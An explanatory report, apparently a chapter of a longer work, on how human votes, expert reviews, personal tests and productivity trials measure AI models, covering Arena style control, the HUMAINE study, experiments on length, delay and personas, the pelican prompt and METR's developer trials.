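Here s is the number of points model A gains from differences in style between the two replies. Arena estimates the effect of style and the ratings together, from all the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points, and A's replies are usually longer. If that much extra length is worth 30 points across the site, A's adjusted lead is 40 points, and A should win about 56% of votes when the replies are equally long.

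*Does Style Matter?* (2024), by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on Arena, reported how the style of replies affected the rankings. A reply's length had much more effect than its headings, lists or bold type. With style held equal, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B moved up, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts. These models are now old, and the effect on today's rankings could be larger or smaller.

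Arena uses the same method to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from people who had been chatting with one model when the site replaced it with two unnamed ones. These voters favoured the reply on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model they had been using, perhaps because the new reply resembled the earlier ones. Arena added a term for each bias.

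Style control can overcorrect, because longer replies sometimes contain more useful information. A reply about a medicine may be longer because it includes a warning that the shorter one omits, and the adjustment will remove some of the credit for that warning. Style control also doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as flattery or false confidence. The effect of style also varies by type of question. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect in web search and returned to unadjusted ratings as the default on that board.

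### Reading an answer and using a result

On the text board of 16–22 November, GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was in thirtieth place with 1482 points. Gemini 4 Carbon led it by 45 points, which means that Gemini should win only about 56% of votes between the two.

On the front-end board, visitors ask for a website or an app and compare two working versions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1824, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash was thirtieth with 1638. That 186-point gap implies that Fable would win about 74% of votes between the two. Each board has its own scale, so 1824 on this board can't be compared with 1527 on the other, but the expected vote shares can be compared.

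One likely reason for the difference is that voters can use the website they are judging. They can click a button and find that it does nothing, whereas a mistake in a written explanation of tax law looks like the rest of the text. Arena (2026) also ranks models on text conversations about software and IT, where voters usually read an answer without seeing it run. On 22 November, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 1529 there and GPT-6 Astra scored 1527, so voters were about equally likely to choose either. On the front-end board a week earlier, GPT-6 Astra scored 1764 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 1625, which implies that voters would choose GPT-6 Astra 69% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the front-end board but outside the top 15 for software conversations.

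Being able to use the result may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks also differ. Models may differ more in how well they build websites than in how well they answer questions about software. A simple calculation shows how both factors could matter. Suppose that when only one of two replies is correct, a certain share of voters recognise and choose it, and that voters otherwise split evenly.

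| Task | A is right | B is right | Voters who pick the only correct reply | A's share of votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 95% | 90% | 80% | 51.5% | 10 |
| Hard project, voters read it | 80% | 40% | 80% | 62% | 85 |
| Hard project, voters use it | 80% | 40% | 95% | 68% | 131 |

On everyday questions, B makes twice as many mistakes as A but is only 10 points behind, because both are usually right. On the hard project, A's lead is much larger, and it grows when voters can test the programs. Researchers could measure the effect of testing alone by giving two groups of voters the same pairs of programs and letting only one group run them.

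Style can even reverse the ranking. Suppose B has a friendlier tone, and 55% of voters pick B when both replies are right or both are wrong. On everyday questions, A's share of the votes then falls to about 47%, and B ends up 19 rating points ahead despite making twice as many mistakes.

People who vote on working websites miss some flaws as well. They will notice a broken menu but probably not insecure password storage. They may also choose the more attractive design, which is a sensible preference but doesn't show which model writes better code.

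### The same models on a systematic index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranked the top models in a different order that November, with Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. Google's launch slide, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, gives the index scores of the Gemini models. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

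| Model | Intelligence Index | Text board | Front-end board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st | 1503 (7th) | 1824 (1st) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2nd | no debut reported | 1766 (5th) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 (3rd) | 1513 (3rd) | 1765 (6th) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1527 (1st) | 1769 (4th) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | outside the top 15 | 1764 (7th) |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 54 | 1490 (joint 18th) | outside the top 10 |

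No OpenAI model was in the top 15 of the text board, but GPT-6.2 Astra had probably not entered that board yet, so its absence doesn't show that voters disliked it. IT之家 reported three major debuts on the text board that week, none from OpenAI, while GPT-6.2 Astra debuted on the front-end and agent boards.

GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that the text board and the index disagree. It joined the text board on 11 September, and in the same week Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the index. By late November, Fable 5.1 was ninth on the text board and GPT-6 Astra was not in the top 15. The gap between them in votes may still be small, since the fifteenth-place model was only 9 points behind Fable 5.1.

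Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are exactly reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated. Four models in the table have a known place on both the index and the text board: Fable 5.2, Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen. The index ranks them in that order. On the text board, Carbon and Fable 5.2 change places. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models,

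ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (4 × 15) = 0.2

Four models are far too few to support a firm conclusion. Two unrelated rankings of four models would agree at least this well 46% of the time, and adding a fifth model could put the correlation anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. For the same four models, the correlation between the index and the front-end board is 0.8. Nearly all of the increase comes from Fable 5.2, which ranks first on the front-end board. Some of that agreement is expected because the index includes coding.

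The index and the text board also use very different tasks. In GDP.pdf, one of the tests Artificial Analysis uses, models must combine evidence from the text, tables and footnotes of long professional documents. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra came first with only 33.2%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%. Tasks this hard leave plenty of room for one model to beat another. Arena describes its text board as a ranking for "everyday chat", where both models will often give a good answer.

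This may be why some old models do so well on the text board. A newer model can be better at difficult work and still write everyday replies that people like less. In November 2026, the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranked 101st, while GPT-5.2, which is about nine months newer, ranked 108th even at its high reasoning setting. For conversations about software, GPT-5.2 ranked higher, at 114th to ChatGPT-4o's 128th. Voters also favored an older model in 2023, when they ranked Anthropic's first Claude model slightly above Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

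### How often voters agree with experts

The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), tested whether ordinary voters make reasonable choices. The researchers used votes comparing GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley then judged the same pairs of replies without seeing the models' names, using search engines to check the facts. On those comparisons, voters agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79% to 90%).

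Voters and experts agreed as often as they did partly because the models were so unequal. If both groups choose the stronger model 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs even if they never respond to the same details (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Today's leading models are much closer in ability, and the differences between their replies are smaller and often harder to check, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how well a voter can choose between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

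Surge AI, a company that sells expert grading, found much less agreement when its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes. They disagreed with 52% of the votes and strongly disagreed with 39%. The company has a commercial interest in showing that amateur votes are unreliable, and its own reviewers may be wrong. But the disagreement is too large to assume that the agreement found in 2024 still holds.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. Voters tended to prefer replies with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. They could have checked by opening the links, but that takes much longer than noticing how many there are. This is stronger evidence against treating votes as judgments of accuracy than Surge AI's review, because it identifies something that voters reward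 and shows that it can be misleading.

Arena's voters are also unlikely to be typical users, and studies that recruit a representative group of raters can test how much this matters.

### What votes capture that benchmarks miss

Arena describes its work as "real-world evaluation", and the best arguments for it concern the weaknesses of benchmarks. Visitors write new prompts every day, so a model can't do well just by memorising answers. There is no maximum score, so a better model can always move ahead. Many requests also have no answer key, such as a wedding toast or a kinder way to word a difficult email. For these, readers' preferences are close to what matters, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure them.

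The argument is weaker for factual questions. New prompts prevent memorisation, but they don't help a voter notice a false claim. The lack of a maximum score helps less than it seems to, because ratings bunch together when voters can't tell the replies apart. More votes can show that a 14-point lead is real, but the leading model will still win only 52% of the votes between the two.

In November 2025 Arena introduced Arena Expert, a leaderboard meant to focus on harder questions. It uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialised knowledge and reasoning. Arena reports that this board separates models more sharply. But Arena selects these prompts by what they ask and doesn't test the people who write them. Someone who pastes in a difficult question from a chemistry course may need the answer because she can't judge it herself.

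Arena's labels can make a preference look like a measure of capability. On its text board, Arena recommends MiMo-V2.6-Pro as a "Daily Driver" with "near-frontier performance at 1/10th the price". The model has 1481 points there, so it should win about 43% of votes against Gemini 4 Carbon. That makes the description fair for someone who wants a cheap chatbot for everyday questions. The other board is more relevant to someone who needs a website, and there MiMo-V2.6-Pro would win only about 30%.

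### Counting what users do

The agent board, which Arena launched in June 2026, relies less on votes. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as files, web pages and a command line. For example, someone might ask an agent to turn a folder of receipts into a budget. Arena tracks signals such as whether the user downloads the file, complains, asks the agent to try again or has to correct it. It combines these into a score that IT之家 reports as a net improvement, with a margin of error.

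In the week of 16–22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led this board with 27.4% ± 3.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 had 19.1% and Gemini 4 Neon had 18.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra was seventh with 13.9%. Fable 5.2's clear lead is another reason to doubt that its seventh place on the text board reflects its capability. The lead also fits the idea that long tasks with a usable result separate models better than short conversations do.

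These signals need interpretation too, and Arena has had to correct some of them. Its "steerability" score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake straight after a user pointed it out. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would have scored 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50%, although the second caused its users much less trouble. Since September 2026, Arena has assessed every reply that it can judge, so getting something right the first time also counts. In October it changed how it detects failed commands, because the old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. An AI judge now looks at what each command was for and what happened.

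The agent board comes closer to measuring usefulness than a vote between two replies does, because people are trying to finish their own tasks. Its results still depend on what users notice. If a model makes a budget that leaves out the rent and the user downloads it without checking, the download counts in the model's favour.

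## Who rates and what sways them: the HUMAINE study and experiments on length and delay

Arena's ratings depend on who visits the site. Prolific, the company through which Vafa and colleagues found their participants, runs a similar contest with people it recruits to match the British and American populations. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report the first results of this project, HUMAINE, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to such raters and so gains if AI companies decide that volunteers' votes aren't good enough. Prolific's *HUMAINE* page promotes its pool of verified participants to AI labs. But the paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and Prolific has published the votes, so outsiders can check the rankings.

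### Recruiting the raters

The team recruited 23,404 adults from 22 groups. Each group combined a country with an age range, an ethnicity or a political affiliation, and one person could take part as a member of several groups. The team estimated each group's preferences and weighted them by the group's share of the population, so a group with few raters would still count in full. This corrects for age, ethnicity and politics, but the team didn't balance the sample by education or gender, and people who take paid surveys online are presumably more at ease with computers than the average adult.

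Each rater chose a topic and wrote at least three messages. Every message went to two unnamed models at once, and the replies appeared side by side. This may put models that reply with questions at a disadvantage. If model A replies by asking which state the rater lives in and the rater types "Ohio", model B also receives "Ohio", even though its own reply contained no such question.

Afterwards, the rater chose model A, model B or a tie on each of four qualities: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety. The rater also voted for an overall winner. In a pilot, 514 Americans had rated chatbots on 30 measures, and their ratings overlapped so much that the team could reduce the measures to these four.

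### The ranking, by age and by group

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models, and the team estimated a 95.6% chance that it really was the best-liked. A DeepSeek model came second, ahead of a close group that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and two of xAI's Grok models. On HELM, a collection of standardised benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 13th at the time. The two lists cover different sets of models, so the twelve-place gap is only a rough guide. The press paid less attention to such differences. Tom's Guide covered an earlier Prolific ranking of 27 models under the headline *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*.

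Age divided the raters more than ethnicity or politics did. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and in Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

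Part of the contrast between age and ethnicity may come from the method. The team's statistical model pulls a group's estimate towards the average when it has little data on that group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which reanalyses HUMAINE votes on 15 models, counts 14,266 votes from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another. Real differences in a group with few votes could therefore look smaller than they are.

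Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, later estimated that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. The finding about age can still be true, because a small difference in preferences can change a model's rank by several places. Suppose 53% of younger people and 47% of older people prefer model X to a typical rival. Someone who knows a voter's age can then guess the vote correctly only 53% of the time. But if models in the middle of the table are one percentage point apart, X will rank about six places higher among younger people than among older people.

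### Where raters see no difference

Ties made up only 10% of the votes for overall winner, compared with 17% to 20% on communication style (depending on the rater's age) and 65% on trust, ethics and safety. On task performance, the share of ties rose from 32% among the youngest raters to 39% among the oldest.

HUMAINE's ratings come from a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. If η is model A's advantage over model B, then

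P(A wins) = e^η / Z,  P(tie) = ν / Z,  P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators, and ν is larger for qualities on which people often see no difference. A tie rate of 10% between equal models means that ν is about 0.22, and a rate of 65% means that it is about 3.7. Suppose A has the same advantage, η = 0.5, on both questions. In 100 votes for overall winner, A would get about 67 and B 25, with 9 ties (the figures are rounded). In 100 votes on trust, A would get 28 and B 10, with 62 ties. A wins 73% of the decided votes in both cases, but researchers would need about 2.4 times as many raters to collect the same number of decided votes on trust.

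Prolific's launch article, *HUMAINE* (2025), offers two explanations for the ties on trust. The leading models may be about equally safe, or the question may not have applied to many of the conversations. A third possibility is that the models differed in ways raters couldn't see. The trust question covered reliability, and health was the most common subject. Someone who asks about a rash and gets two calm, plausible replies will probably call a tie on trust, even if one is wrong. The votes can't settle which explanation is right, but they show that ordinary conversations give people little basis for comparing models on reliability.

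Raters aged 18 to 34 called 32% of comparisons a tie on task performance, but fewer than 10% a tie overall. So in at least 22% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner even though they had rated the models equal at the task.

Prolific found that a single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the five votes. A rater who likes one model tends to favour it on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. A high "task performance" score on HUMAINE therefore partly reflects how likeable raters found the model.

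### A strong model in 38th place

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 for difficult reasoning and long tasks, and its family of models did very well on coding and security benchmarks. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that Sol entered Prolific's ranking 38th out of 54. The ratings imply that it would win only 33% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 Chat, an older OpenAI model tuned for conversation.

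Fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations involve technical help, so few raters asked for the kind of work that Sol was built to do. Sol also wrote short replies, which raters who voted against it complained about. GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model that OpenAI aimed at everyday business tasks, ranked 27th. In 199 conversations comparing the two, Terra won 74% of the decided votes on task performance. Those raters may have been right, because a fuller reply may well be better for planning a holiday. But anyone who took their votes as a general ranking of capability would place the two models in the wrong order for hard problems.

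HUMAINE uses a representative sample, so it is a better guide than Arena to what the British and American public likes. However, its ranking is not much closer than Arena's to benchmark rankings.

To find out what wins votes, Prolific had a language model score conversations for various features and compared the scores with 49,383 votes. With the overall strength of the two models held equal, a reply that was one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal won about 56% of the time. A more flattering reply won about 53%, and one whose confidence better matched its evidence won 48%. That last disadvantage equals about 16 points on Arena's scale, slightly more than the gap between first and third place on the text board in November. The effect on a model's rating would usually be smaller, since few models would differ that much in every conversation.

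Wordier replies won slightly less than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with Arena's finding that length strongly affects votes. The scoring model may have counted only padding, not useful detail, as wordiness. Prolific's raters disliked "walls of text" but also marked Sol down for being brief. In real conversations, longer replies usually say more, so an experiment can separate the effects of length and content in a way that votes alone can't.

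### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models explain the same answers at different lengths. In this part of the study, 179 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some groups had difficult multiple-choice questions and another had trivia. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o supplied the answers, and got 50% to 63% of them right.

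Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest kind, about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The researchers also varied the stated confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure".

People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones as if length made no difference (a Bayes factor of 25). For short explanations compared with a bare answer, the Bayes factor was over 100. The effect is therefore very probably real, but Bayes factors don't measure how large it is.

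The longer explanations didn't help people spot mistakes. To measure this, the researchers calculated how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. People scored 0.57 with the bare answers and 0.54 with the long explanations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Trusting a longer explanation is reasonable for someone who can check its steps, but most of these participants couldn't. When participants overruled the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's own answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Length is also a better sign of knowledge in people than in chatbots. A student who doesn't understand a physics problem will usually struggle to write a hundred words about it, but a language model can do so easily.

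Stated confidence also had a strong effect, and here people's trust could be useful. A model's internal probabilities help predict whether its answer is right, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same scale. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched those probabilities, with "I am not sure" going with a low one, people's score for GPT-3.5 rose to 0.69, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations. They selected these cases from existing ratings, so nobody had used a chatbot that always worded its doubts this way. But the result suggests that people can make good use of honest hedging, even though Prolific's raters slightly preferred answers without it.

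### Waiting for a reply

A pause before a reply can also change how people rate it. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, a study led from New York University. They asked 240 American adults to complete three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. Each person had the same delay throughout, about 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first words of each reply. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

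| Rating out of 7 | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Usefulness | 6.19 | 6.44 | lower than at 9 seconds, but not significantly |

The nine-second group gave the highest ratings for usefulness. The differences were small, and delay explained 3% to 4% of the variation in either rating. It had no significant effect on clarity, relevance, understanding, trust or whether the replies met expectations.

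The result for usefulness is also fairly weak evidence. If delay had no effect, differences that large would still occur about 3% of the time. With seven ratings, the chance of at least one such fluke is about 18% if the ratings are independent. The result for thoughtfulness is stronger, because differences as large as those would occur only 0.7% of the time in a single test. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the replies weren't identical across groups, but all the replies came from the same model, and the three groups used it in much the same way.

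Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Some in the 20-second group suspected a fault, and one wondered whether the internet connection had dropped. NYU Tandon's summary, *Faster Isn't Better*, says that slower chatbots "seem more intelligent", but participants were asked to rate thoughtfulness and usefulness, not intelligence.

Many chatbots offer a quick mode and a slower one that works through a problem before answering. The slower mode is often more accurate on hard questions, so people who choose between the two have good reason to associate waiting with quality. The association is much weaker between chatbots from different companies, because a delay can also come from busy servers or a poor connection. In the experiment, the delay was unrelated to quality because the software simply held the reply back.

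The study also doesn't show that a slow model would win a direct comparison, because each participant experienced only one speed. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people talked with several virtual characters that replied at different speeds. Most said they would use the fastest system, and they rejected the slowest. A nine-second pause might therefore raise a model's rating when someone uses only that model, but lose it votes on a site where a rival's reply is already on the screen.

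### A change of persona

Jones and Bergen (2025) also delayed their chatbots' messages in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, to imitate the time a person needs to read and type. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person. In this version, 284 students and online workers took part in 1,023 rounds of up to five minutes each.

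The researchers told GPT-4.5 to convince the judge that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. In one version of the instructions, they also told it to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time without the persona and 73% of the time with it. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the rate rose from 38% to 56%. The researchers had chosen this persona because it did best in an earlier trial of five prompts, so an ordinary persona might have a smaller effect.

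This test measured how human a chatbot seemed, not how capable it was. The underlying model was the same with and without the persona. Judges mostly made small talk and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of rounds. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned how the other party wrote. Small talk and writing style were sensible things to use when looking for a human. Judges who chose the other party as human because it lacked knowledge were among the most likely to be right, so a chatbot that showed everything it knew would have given itself away.

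*HumT DumT* (2025) found that people tended to prefer chatbot replies with a less human-like tone in two collections of votes. So a persona that does well in a Turing test could do badly on Arena.

The results for the two weakest performers are the clearest sign that the test doesn't track capability. Judges picked GPT-4o without a persona as the human 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. GPT-4o can write software and explain tax law, while ELIZA mostly turns people's statements back into questions. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

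## Personal tests: how users compare models and how well they judge the benefit

Arena and HUMAINE combine the preferences of thousands of strangers. Someone choosing a model for her work may care more about how it handles her own prompts. Of the 51 volunteers whom Itzhak and colleagues surveyed about vibe checks, 82% had done one, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The figures are probably lower for the general public, because nearly all the volunteers were technical people, 92% used AI every day, and people who never test models had little reason to answer the survey.

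When the researchers asked the volunteers how they judge an answer, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well it fits into their work. Their most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side.

### Different prompts, different criteria

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and technology news. Each named a model, described at least one prompt or task, and gave an opinion of the result. The researchers chose the comparisons for variety, so the collection doesn't show how common any habit is. They used two language models, also chosen by vibe check, to pick out the relevant passages, and then corrected the selections.

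People who test models differ in both what they ask and how they judge the answer. Suppose two people want help with a household budget. One types a deliberately vague request to see whether the model asks about her income before giving advice, and she judges the response on patience and clarity. The other pastes in his spreadsheet, demands a formula with no explanation, and checks whether it works. They could recommend different models and both be right about their own needs, but a reader who saw only their verdicts would think one of them had made a mistake.

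### How a rewritten prompt changed the winner

To see how much this matters, Itzhak and colleagues took 100 short programming problems from a benchmark and invented four users with different levels of skill. One, a beginner, was a student with limited experience who wanted very clear, well-explained code. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have phrased it. Two models then answered, and AI judges picked a winner on the user's behalf. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges compared the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, and gave more weight to those the user cared about.

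One of the contests was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. These are GPT-5.1's win rates:

| Imaginary user | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. That suited the imaginary beginner, so GPT-OSS-20B won nearly every time. When the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 did much better on clarity and tone. Presumably it could always explain its code, but the original prompts contained no request for an explanation. A neutral rewording made little difference, so the personal details probably mattered more than the change of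 words.

No real beginners took part, however. The judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and a third model, so two of the three were judging their own answers. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the AI judges' decisions on other pairs of models. They agreed with the judges 89% of the time on original prompts. Only eight of the 32 comparisons used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was lower and the result inconclusive. The 77% is therefore much less certain than the 3%. The effect also varied between models: when two versions of Qwen3 competed, the larger one won 54% of the time for the beginner with either kind of prompt.

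The experiment shows that a user's judgment of which model is better can reverse even when neither model has changed. Someone who gets a curt answer to a bare prompt has learned how the model behaves by default, but she would have to ask for a good explanation to find out whether it can give one.

### How much five prompts can show

Even with well-written prompts, a personal test is usually very short. Take the two models from the tax example, where A succeeds on 80% of tasks and B on 70%, and suppose someone gives both the same five prompts. If p is a model's success rate, its chance of getting exactly k of the five right is

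P(k) = [5! / (k!(5 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k)

A then has a 33% chance of a perfect score, and B has a 17% chance. If the models' mistakes are independent, A scores higher 50% of the time, B scores higher 23% of the time, and they tie 27% of the time. The weaker model therefore matches or beats the stronger one half the time. This falls to about 29% with 20 prompts, 15% with 50, and 6% with 100.

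The models' mistakes may not be independent, since some prompts are hard for both. In the extreme case, B succeeds only on prompts where A also does. B can then never beat A, so the tester would no longer pick the wrong model. But the two models would differ on only one prompt in ten, so with five prompts she would see no difference 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

These calculations also assume that she can tell a right answer from a wrong one. They leave out the effects of tone, length and brand, which she couldn't remove by testing more prompts.

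### A pelican on a bicycle

Some people reuse one prompt for years to compare each new model with earlier ones. The best-known example is Simon Willison's "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG describes a picture in code, so a model that writes only text can still draw one. Willison has tagged 161 blog posts with the test. Castillo (2026) notes in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* that the drawings are often among the most popular comments when programmers discuss a new model on the forum Hacker News.

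The test began as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models, but better drawings mostly came from more useful models. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026) describes an exception from April 2026. A compressed model from the Chinese company Alibaba, small enough to run on a laptop, drew a correct bicycle frame. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released that morning, got the frame wrong twice. Willison then tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Alibaba's model, partly because its code included the comment "Sunglasses on flamingo!" He still very much doubted that the laptop model was more powerful or useful, and recommended it only for drawing a pelican on a bicycle.

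Many readers suspected that AI companies were training their models to draw pelicans on bicycles. To test this, Castillo had seven models draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, for 1,008 drawings. An AI judge rated them from 1 to 5. A model trained for this task should have drawn pelicans on bicycles better than its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles would predict. Averaged over all seven models, the combination ranked 42nd of 48, and no model did significantly better on it than expected.

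That is evidence against blatant cheating but not against a modest amount. The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller boost. It also relied on a single AI judge, and it could not detect whether a company had trained its model to draw well in general, as Castillo writes that Google openly does. Such training would improve a model's pelican drawings without improving its ability at unrelated tasks such as tax law.

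Willison (2026) praised the experiment and called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific". Single drawings are also hard to interpret. In November 2026, Willison asked Meta's Muse Ember to draw a pelican at each of its six reasoning settings. One attempt failed, and the others didn't consistently improve with more reasoning. The drawings were about as good as those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. With one drawing per setting, this could be luck, or the more expensive model's strengths may not help much with drawing pelicans.

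### Developers who felt faster

Many people judge a model by whether it saves them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tested how well experienced programmers can judge this. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, the researchers then simulated a coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When developers could use it, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

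| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed | Equivalent for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The 95% interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but a 20% time saving doesn't fit the data. The measured times were the developers' own records of how long they spent on each task, so their overall impression contradicted what they had recorded.

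The developers were fairly good at judging time in general, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who spent 71 minutes on a task with AI could not see that it would have taken her 60 without. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make it feel faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible.

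The conditions were unusually hard for an AI. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the AI didn't know the projects' unwritten rules. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. *METR (2025)*, an article on how the organisation communicates its research, describes its worry that readers would conclude from the result that AI tools are generally useless. The trial measured how useful the AI was to one kind of expert, and a beginner on a small new project might have saved a lot of time with the same model.

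### Why METR's estimate changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work on a task on their own for some time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers no longer trust the trial's results. For the ten original developers who returned, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

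The tools had improved, but more developers were also declining to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer told METR (2026) that he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

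For example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would halve the total time for all nine, from 36 hours to 18. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured time saving will be zero.

METR therefore thinks the second trial probably underestimates the benefit, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to how current models affect programmers' speed. It doesn't show that the first group judged their own speed correctly, because they were judging older tools.

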